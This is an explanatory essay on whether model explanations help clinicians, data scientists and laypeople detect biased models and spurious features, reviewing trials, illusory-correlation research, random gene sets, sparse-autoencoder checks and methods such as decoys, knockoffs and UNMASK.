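Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023, to test how clinicians would diagnose patients, which ratings of imaginary models don't show. According to The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For every patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

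Clinicians assessed the first two cases without help, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. (AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) mentions only the six cases with predictions.) A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw explanations. Some of the models were systematically biased, and their explanations highlighted areas of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, such as areas that reflect bone density.

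Clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. With predictions, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. "This was surprisingly not the case," she said. The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost with the biased models, not much more than the 1.5 points they added when the model was sound. If clinicians had recognised and ignored the biased models, the loss should have nearly disappeared. Most of the loss came from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed an illness the patient didn't have.

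This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who relies on expert checks. However, the participants were clinicians who treat patients, not radiologists or experienced model auditors, and they completed the trial as an online survey. The trial measured their diagnoses, so some may have found a heatmap strange without knowing what to conclude from it. Medical training wasn't enough, but without a lay group the trial can't show whether it made a difference.

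A smaller experiment suggests that explanations can lower experts' confidence when a model is wrong without making their answers more accurate. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, first alone and then with a model's predictions. Thirteen also saw heatmaps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. When the model was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points with or without these explanations. Their confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with explanations and by 0.06 without them. The groups are small, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference in confidence.

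### The wider evidence on clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Jabbour's trial isn't among them, so the review is largely separate evidence. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. The review counts these as positive results, which is questionable because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

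Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results, and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, even though the cases included deliberate errors. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

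One of the two successful studies showed doctors similar cases, and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these methods worked because clinicians had to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region of an image. This seems plausible, but the studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

Heatmaps have a poorer record in the more rigorous studies. A model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% changed for the worse. The review also describes an experiment in which heatmaps did not reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions across 2,760 decisions about mammograms. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because people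 had designed the explanations by hand.

Most of the 51 studies are weak. The median number of participants is ten, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Their review also includes one study whose participants were not experts. That study is the largest, and its 118 participants make up about 14% of the 861 people the review counts as clinicians. It also provides the strongest evidence that counterfactuals work better than heatmaps, so that conclusion may not apply to doctors.

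Explanations sometimes improve experts' diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases, and those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its standard answer.

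People's accuracy when using a model is a poor measure of whether they can detect its faults. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time without catching any of its mistakes. An explanation that makes people follow the model more often can therefore raise their accuracy as long as the model works well.

### The same task at different levels of expertise

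*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which clinicians and laypeople faced the same biased model. The 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople each read eight summaries of calls to a crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

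Without advice from a model, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw recommendations from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for these men. With these recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men among clinicians, and 1.55 times as high among non-experts. For Muslim men, compared with men whose religion the summary didn't mention, the odds were 1.49 times as high among clinicians and 1.72 times as high among non-experts. When the model flagged a risk of violence without recommending what to do, the disparities disappeared in both groups.

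This is the closest match between the two groups in any of these studies, and expertise gave little or no protection. However, deciding whether to call the police is not strictly a medical question, so the clinicians may not have had much relevant expertise. Participants also saw no explanations, so they would have had to notice a pattern across the model's eight recommendations to discover that it relied on race.

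Experience made more difference when the task was within the experts' own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Even the most experienced therefore misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

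These suggestions also came without explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study in which Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with the help of a model and explanations, some of which were deliberately incorrect or misleading. The incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. People who know birds can presumably see when an explanation doesn't fit the bird. Fel reports that crowd workers predicted a classifier's answers less well with uninformative explanations than with none.

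*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. When a language model explained the prediction, laypeople became more accurate if the prediction was right and less accurate if it was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that vague explanations were often more convincing. The physicians were more resistant to wrong predictions and did best with no explanation.

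But laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians suggested possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. People may think harder before looking at the model's answer when they have to name a disease than when they only choose between two options, so the task could explain part of the difference between the groups. The physicians' resistance also had limits, since both groups deferred more to the model when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

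Laypeople don't always follow a wrong explanation, either. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, both the participants and the model had got some cases wrong. In those cases, seeing the explanation for the model's wrong answer moved participants' judgement towards the right one. Apparently, a bad explanation can help even untrained people notice that an answer is wrong, if the explanation is clear enough for them to assess.

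### How each group fails

Some commonly cited weaknesses of experts and laypeople have much better evidence than others, and time pressure is one of the less well supported. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports considerable concern that clinicians will rely too heavily on models when they are rushed or overworked, but no experiment discussed here varied how much time clinicians had. The nearest evidence in the review by Ud Din and colleagues comes from a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received a model's predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. These physicians did not defer to the model, but the study wasn't designed to test the effect of time pressure.

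| Failure | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept an unfaithful but plausible explanation | Good for trust: doctors rated models 1.11 points higher for a plausible heatmap with a low faithfulness score (Han and colleagues) | Invented explanations and few participants |
| Experts follow a flawed model although its explanation looks wrong | Good for diagnosis: accuracy fell by 9.1 points in Jabbour's trial | Nothing on whether clinicians noticed the flaw |
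| Experts defer under time pressure | None | An experiment that varies the time available |
| Laypeople can't recognise an artefact that takes domain knowledge to see | Indirect: students rated models almost the same whether the heatmap marked the right or wrong part of the lung (Han and colleagues) | A test with a real artefact and both groups |
| Laypeople lean on whatever score they see | Weak: one significant test out of four, and none on X-rays (Han and colleagues) | A larger study |
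| Laypeople believe a wrong explanation more readily than experts do | Moderate: misleading explanations of birds hurt non-experts more, and Xu and colleagues found a similar difference for skin conditions | The skin study gave the groups different tasks |
| Both groups follow biased recommendations | Good for decisions: clinicians and non-experts were swayed to a similar degree (Adam and colleagues) | No explanations, so no features to judge |

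## How plausible stories mislead

People who learn that a model uses a feature can often think of a reason why it should matter, even when it shouldn't. Experts' preference for plausible explanations can therefore lead them to accept spurious features. The more easily people can explain a spurious feature, the less a plausible explanation does to show that a feature is legitimate.

### What a story is worth

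Suppose a person looks at a feature and either finds a convincing story about why it predicts the answer or fails to find one. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the feature is legitimate once they have a story:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(story | legitimate) / P(story | spurious)

Start from even odds, and suppose people find stories for 95% of legitimate features and 80% of spurious ones. Finding a story multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability that the feature is legitimate from 50% to only 54%. Failing to find one multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.20, or a quarter, so the feature is now 80% likely to be spurious. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of observer:

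| Stories found for legitimate features | Stories found for spurious features | Chance of legitimacy with a story | Chance of legitimacy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

For the observer in the top row, "this makes no sense" is much better evidence than "this makes sense", but it is also rarer, because only one feature in eight puzzles this observer. In the bottom row, both reactions are weak evidence. That row is closer to the detector of fake hotel reviews, where useful features like "Chicago" often puzzle people.

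The starting odds matter too, but people tend to neglect them. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict the outcome that best fits their impression of a case, with little regard for how probable it was beforehand. If only one in ten of a model's strange features is legitimate, a story from the observer in the middle row raises the chance that a given feature is legitimate to just 35%.

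These percentages are invented. To estimate how often people come up with plausible stories for spurious features, researchers need features they know are meaningless. Psychologists and biologists have produced many.

### Signs that clinicians expected to see

In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which patients draw people and clinicians infer the patients' personalities from the drawings. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) report in *Illusory Correlation* that 91% of the clinicians said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said a large head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such connections.

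The Chapmans then showed drawings to students with no training in the test. They paired each drawing with statements about the person who had supposedly made it, and arranged the pairs so that no type of drawing went with any particular trait. The students still reported the connections the clinicians believed in. This is an *illusory correlation*, a connection that people report even though it is absent, weak, or reversed in the data.

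Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarises the follow-up experiments. Students who looked at the drawings on three successive days made the same mistake. So did students who could sort the cards, take notes and win a $20 prize for accuracy, and students who heard the test described but never saw a drawing. When the Chapmans reversed the correlations, so that suspicious people drew unusual eyes less often than other people did, students reported the false connection less often, but many still reported it.

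The clinicians' agreement was poor evidence that they were right, because they shared the associations that misled the students. Experience didn't correct them, perhaps because people remember suspicious patients who drew staring eyes and forget trusting patients who drew the same thing. Majority votes on a model's features deserve caution for the same reason. The crowd workers who cleaned up the newsgroup classifier also agreed with one another, but a test on new data supported their choices.

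A second study, from 1969, found that plausible but invalid signs can keep people from noticing valid ones. It looked at inkblot responses as supposed signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. The 32 clinicians reported invalid signs that fitted popular associations and did not report less obvious signs that were valid. Students did the same, even when the valid signs were correlated with the label in the materials they saw. When the Chapmans removed the plausible invalid signs, the students noticed the valid ones.

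Training can make the illusion worse. Watts and colleagues describe a later experiment in which students judged which scales of a personality questionnaire went with ten descriptions of behaviour. None of the descriptions was linked to one scale more than another. Undergraduates reported a connection for six of the ten, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine.

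Unlike the clinicians, people checking a model don't have to detect the correlation, because a faithful explanation has already established that the model uses the feature. They only have to judge whether the correlation is meaningful, but they would do so using the same wrong associations the clinicians had.

### Gene sets chosen at random

Cancer researchers often argue that a biological mechanism is important by finding a set of genes that respond to it in cells or mice, then showing that the activity of these genes in tumours predicts how long patients live. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tried this with three gene sets unrelated to cancer. One set responded to laughing after a meal, another responded to social defeat in mice, and the third differed in activity between skin cells from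 different parts of the body. All three predicted survival among 295 breast-cancer patients.

They then compared 47 published gene sets for breast cancer with random sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the published sets were not significantly better than random ones, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes passed the usual test of significance, which only 5% should pass if genes had no connection with survival.

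Both published and random gene sets could predict survival because tumours with more dividing cells are more dangerous, and cell division affects a huge number of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes that rise and fall with a known marker of it in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of the genes measured correlated with this index. After they adjusted for the index, most published and random sets lost nearly all their ability to predict survival. Removing only the known cell-division genes from a set was not enough to remove the signal, just as removing the metal token was not enough in the pneumonia X-rays.

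A random gene set does predict survival, and the main results held in a second group of patients, so by some standards the set is not spurious. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* describes a way to extract useful genes from random sets. But the correlation can't support a story about a mechanism, because a researcher could have told one about almost any set.

Cancer research gives some idea of how easy it is to find a plausible story. *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes* cites de Magalhães's finding that 15,233 of the 17,371 human genes with at least one paper about them (87.7%) also had a paper mentioning cancer. On the dominant view, only a few hundred genes drive cancer. If there are 500 and all of them have a paper mentioning cancer, so do 87% of the other genes studied. Finding such a paper then raises the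 chance that a gene drives cancer from 2.9% to 3.3%.

*A survey of methods and tools* describes a more direct test from evolutionary biology. Pavlidis and colleagues simulated a fruit-fly chromosome that had evolved without natural selection, then scanned it for genes that selection had favoured. Every gene the scan picked out was therefore a false positive. When they searched the literature on these genes, they still found sensible reasons for selection to have favoured them.

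False positives may also be the results an expert hopes to see. Neuroscientists look for categories of genes whose activity varies across the brain in the same way as some trait. In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, researchers replaced the trait with random numbers. In mice, the standard method linked these numbers to "regulation of synaptic plasticity" 23% of the time and to "learning" 20% of the time. Brain-related categories were among the worst affected, so a neuroscientist would have found many of the errors convincing.

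Some cancer researchers think Venet and colleagues overstated the problem. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated sets separated patients only weakly, and that Venet and colleagues tested those sets on a single group of patients and counted a correlation in either direction as a success. A real theory predicts the direction, and requiring the correct one would halve the number of chance successes. That is a fair point, but in one comparison 77% of random sets predicted survival, and half of that is still far too many.

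Testing on several groups of patients may help more, at least in some cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of over five million random gene sets, only 1,138 predicted the outcome in all of the first three groups of patients, and none of those did in a fourth. A correlation therefore proves more in some diseases than in others, and researchers have to measure how much with random gene sets each time.

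### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would catch faults in a dataset with the help of explanations. Eleven people at a large technology company examined a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six of them used a generalized additive model, like the one for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, a feature attribution method. Four of the problems they could have found were in the data:

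| Fault | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |

That is 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. People did better on two broader problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that 20 mistakes were too few to show how to improve it.

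The false ages made the model's predictions jump at 38. One participant saw the jump on the graph and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran extra tests on the data, found that they agreed with the explanation about age, and said that nothing was wrong. The tests agreed because the fault was in the data, and anything computed from those data would reproduce it.

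Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This didn't significantly change how reasonable people found the explanations. It did lower their confidence in the model, but few in either group voiced suspicion, and both groups rated the model's readiness for use similarly. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above neutral. One respondent who saw the rearranged names wrote that education, job, marriage and race made sense as signs of a high income. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations.

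Some people who missed a fault hadn't invented a story but trusted the tools because the tools were popular. Neither study had a group that worked without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, an experiment with 119 practitioners. People who had explanatory charts spent a fifth as long on the questions as people without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate, a problem that interactive tools didn't solve.

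The researchers think people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model of who survived the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and the user has to say what change would reverse the prediction. Changing the passenger's age to 70 would not reverse it, because the passenger was travelling first class, but this answer sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. In exploratory analyses, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism.

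### Readable features from random parts

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features to explain, so researchers often use a language model to name them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a good name shows that the autoencoder has learned anything.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal activity from a set of features. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers either froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from random starting points. They trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. They applied these versions to the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

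The readability test used 200 features from each version. A language model was given up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description of it. A second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for a fully trained autoencoder and 88% for one whose directions had stayed near their random starting points, compared with 50% for guessing. The near-random and random versions had features for kindness, measurements and future deadlines.

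The closest match is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees as it learned. With a completely random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%. Even those features are a problem for anyone who treats a readable name as proof, because training hadn't determined what activated them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues had reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders could be used to interpret language models whose own weights were random.

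One possible reason is that related passages produce similar activity in Gemma, so some random directions will match a recognisable topic by chance. A feature's name may then accurately describe the text that activates it without describing anything the model uses as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as proof that the method fails.

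### Predicting the direction first

Someone who has already seen a result can usually invent a story to explain it, whichever way it went. The pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk, which a doctor could explain by their more intensive care, but if it had rated them as high-risk, the doctor could have pointed to their weaker lungs. One remedy is to tell the judge only which feature the model uses and ask them to predict whether it raises or lowers the score.

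This makes it harder to find a story for a spurious feature. Suppose again that people find stories for 80% of spurious features and 95% of legitimate ones, and that their stories predict the right direction half the time for spurious features and 90% of the time for legitimate ones. They then find a story with a correct prediction for 40% of spurious features and about 86% of legitimate ones. If a feature was equally likely to be spurious or legitimate beforehand, such a story raises the chance that it is legitimate to 68%, compared with 54% for a story alone.

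*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* describes a version of this method used on a model that predicts when children in intensive care can safely come off a breathing tube. The model's rules defined groups of patients, and clinicians rated how likely each group was to do well. The researchers ranked the groups by these ratings and again by the patients' actual outcomes. They treated a large difference between the two rankings as more serious when the clinicians agreed with one another.

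Some evidence suggests that such ratings help. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* cites an earlier study in which people rated rules a model had learned. The ratings exposed hidden confounders, and using the ratings improved predictions on data from elsewhere but not on the original test set. We would expect that pattern if people had removed shortcuts. But the method can't catch a shortcut that works in the expected direction. For example, raters would expect a chest drain to raise a model's score for a collapsed lung, so they wouldn't flag it as a shortcut.

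### Decoys and blind judges

Another remedy is to mix in *decoys*, features that the model doesn't use, without telling the judge which they are. The share of decoys for which the judge finds a convincing story estimates P(story | spurious). If a radiologist can explain 16 of 20 decoys, the estimate is 80%, and that radiologist's stories about real features deserve little weight. With only 20 decoys, though, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

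Decoys have to resemble the features they are mixed with. Venet and colleagues matched their random gene sets in size to the published ones, because larger sets predict survival more often. For a text classifier, decoy words should be about as common as the real ones. Even then, a random word may be easier to dismiss than a real shortcut, which correlates with the label in the data. Features from models with planted shortcuts would be better decoys, though they take more work to produce.

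*Blinding* the judge means hiding information that could prompt a story, such as the model's accuracy, its answer, or which features are decoys. Pfungst did something similar with Hans's questioners, and the dermatologists who audited the skin-cancer classifiers were also blinded. The Chapmans' inkblot study indirectly supports hiding the features' names too, at least while someone checks which features go with the answer. Students in that study found the valid signs only after the tempting ones were removed. However, a judge eventually has to know what a feature is to decide whether it is legitimate.

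Warning people is probably not enough. Watts and colleagues report that telling people about a related bias, the tendency to think they knew the answer all along, has mostly failed to reduce it. They also mention a proposal that people explicitly weigh the prior odds against the likelihood ratio, as in the calculation above, but nobody had tested it.

### Knockoffs

When researchers search thousands of features for ones that go with a label, some will match it by luck. *Knockoffs* are artificial decoys that limit how many of these get through. For each feature, a program generates a copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without looking at the labels. The researcher then fits a classifier to the features and their copies together and computes for each feature *j*

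*W*ⱼ = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its copy|

A feature with no connection to the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many won by at least *t* through luck. To keep false discoveries to about 10%, the researcher chooses the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

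and keeps the features with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed the threshold of *t* = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below their copies by at least that much, and that about 13 of the 129 might be false discoveries.

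The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a doubtful match for features that are often inactive. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. Passing the test shows only that a feature is associated with the label, so the tag at hospital A would pass easily.

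## Testing a judgement by changing the feature or the data

A feature can correlate with the label and strike every judge as absurd, yet do no harm because the model barely uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the feature or the data and see what happens. They can do this in three ways, illustrated here with the model that predicts disease from hospital A's tag:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it checks |
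|---|---|---|
| Edit the feature | Pastes the tag onto untagged X-rays and counts how many the model now calls diseased | Whether the model uses the tag |
| Remove it and retrain | Erases every tag and trains a new model, which has to use the lungs and scores 80% instead of 90% | How much of the score depended on the tag |
| Break the link | Tests the original model on X-rays where the tag is equally common among healthy and diseased patients, and accuracy falls to 50% | Whether relying on the tag causes mistakes |

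Editing the feature checks the first step of the inference, that the model uses the feature identified in the explanation. Breaking the link between the feature and the label checks the second step, the judgement that the feature shouldn't decide the answer, though only by the generalisability standard. Retraining checks whether the model can do without the feature, and so whether acting on the judgement is worthwhile.

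Each test can mislead. An edited X-ray may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee therefore compared their edits with random ones. A retrained model may rely on another trace of the same feature, as with the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays. Researchers can deliberately break a link only if they know which test images have the feature.

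### Reversing the link

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, show how much the choice of test data matters. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays chosen so that a patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They then used three test sets: the dataset's original one, a balanced one in which sex and disease were unrelated, and an inverted one in which 95% of the X-rays had the combinations that were rare in training. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the internal features meant for the disease, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

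| Training | AUC, original | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rare combinations repeated more often | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| The same, with a penalty for mixing features of sex and disease | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The ordinary network scored the same on the original and balanced sets, so a developer who compared only those two would have missed the shortcut that the inverted set revealed. But a network that used only sex would have scored 0.05 on the inverted set, so this one must also have learned something about the lungs.

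Rebalancing the training data nearly closed the gap, although the network's internal features still contained a good deal of information about sex. A model can encode an attribute without relying on it, as Sutariya and Petersen stressed about race. A weak spurious correlation may also do little harm. Müller and Berens varied the strength of the correlation in a set of handwritten digits and found that correction made a substantial difference only when the spurious feature matched the label more than 85% of the time.

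### UNMASK

The researchers chose the spurious feature in these X-rays themselves. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both the search for spurious features in text classifiers and the tests of whether a classifier uses them. Its main experiments used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled the same way as SNLI, and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any example, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The program then kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate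 part, and selected the ten that scored best.

So far this shows only that the patterns predict labels in the dataset. The next stage is to screen for signs that the classifier relies on them, using examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label from the one it predicts. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly give these examples the label that usually goes with it.

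Suppose 200 sentence pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the classifier wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 200 comparable pairs without a negation word, it makes this mistake 30 times. The error rates are 30% and 15%, and the rate for both groups together is 90/400, or 22.5%. The test statistic is

*z* = (0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6

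If negation words made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tries. But the pairs with negation words might be harder for some other reason, so the screen can't prove that the words caused the errors.

In the last stage, one language model therefore rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another developer checks that the label is still correct. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a small minimum.

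All ten features passed the screen for both classifiers, but the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the feature is present with the odds when it is absent.

| Feature | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average drop after editing (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
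| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

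The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a model need not use a feature just because the feature strongly predicts a label, although the claim is true in general. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drops for two features that they confirmed for BERT. The pattern also occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

The smaller effects are also less certain, because some edits changed the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had not kept it. In the worst case, where each of those six lowered the classifier's probability by the full 100 points, they alone would reduce the average by 6 points. The smallest effects that counted as genuine were just under 7 points. The edits can also change other things about a sentence, and they often removed several patterns at once.

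As a control, the researchers ran the program on film reviews, where it found words such as "excellent" and "stupid". The edits confirmed none of the five features they could test on one dataset and none of the eight on another. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a rewrite without "excellent" still had to praise the film, and the classifier still recognised the praise. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores these words. Choosing what an edit must preserve requires deciding beforehand which features are legitimate.

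The confirmed features helped correct the classifiers. One method trains a simple model on the spurious features alone, so that the main model gains little from learning them again. It was tested on HANS, a test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, where guessing scores 50%. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to 65%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

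Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on online comments labelled as toxic or not, and measured accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by the features the program discovered raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used groups labelled by hand. The program found terms for six of the eight identities in the data without being told to look for them, but missed "male" and "female". With a different correction method, however, a simple list of words associated with toxicity worked better than the program's features.

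Of the ten features that the edits confirmed in this collection, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. This feature is probably legitimate, because an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The program can show that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether the feature is spurious. It also can't test features that are hard to write as a rule, such as a comment's topic or style.

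### Penalising explanations

Once people have judged a feature to be spurious, they can build that judgement into training. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = prediction error + λ × |importance of the feature − importance it should have|

An explanation method measures the feature's importance, and the user specifies what that importance should be, which is 0 for a spurious feature. The number λ sets how much weight matching this value gets relative to accuracy.

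One experiment used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones did. Software marked areas whose colour differed from typical white skin as patches, and training penalised any importance the network gave them. On photographs without patches, the penalty raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. But leaving every photograph with a patch out of the training data gave 0.59, so the penalty did only slightly better than this simpler remedy.

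The effect was larger in an artificial example. Each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were reversed in testing. An ordinary network got 0.2% right, and the penalty raised this to 31.0%. This is better than guessing (10%) but shows that the network still relied heavily on colour.

A third experiment, which used criminal records to predict reoffending, shows why removing a feature may not remove its influence. Among people who didn't reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly recommended prison for 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network barely helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, also differed between the groups. When Rieger and colleagues instead trained the network to give race more importance, the rates fell to 39% and 20%. In this case, someone who judged that race should have no importance would have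 chosen the less fair of the two corrections.

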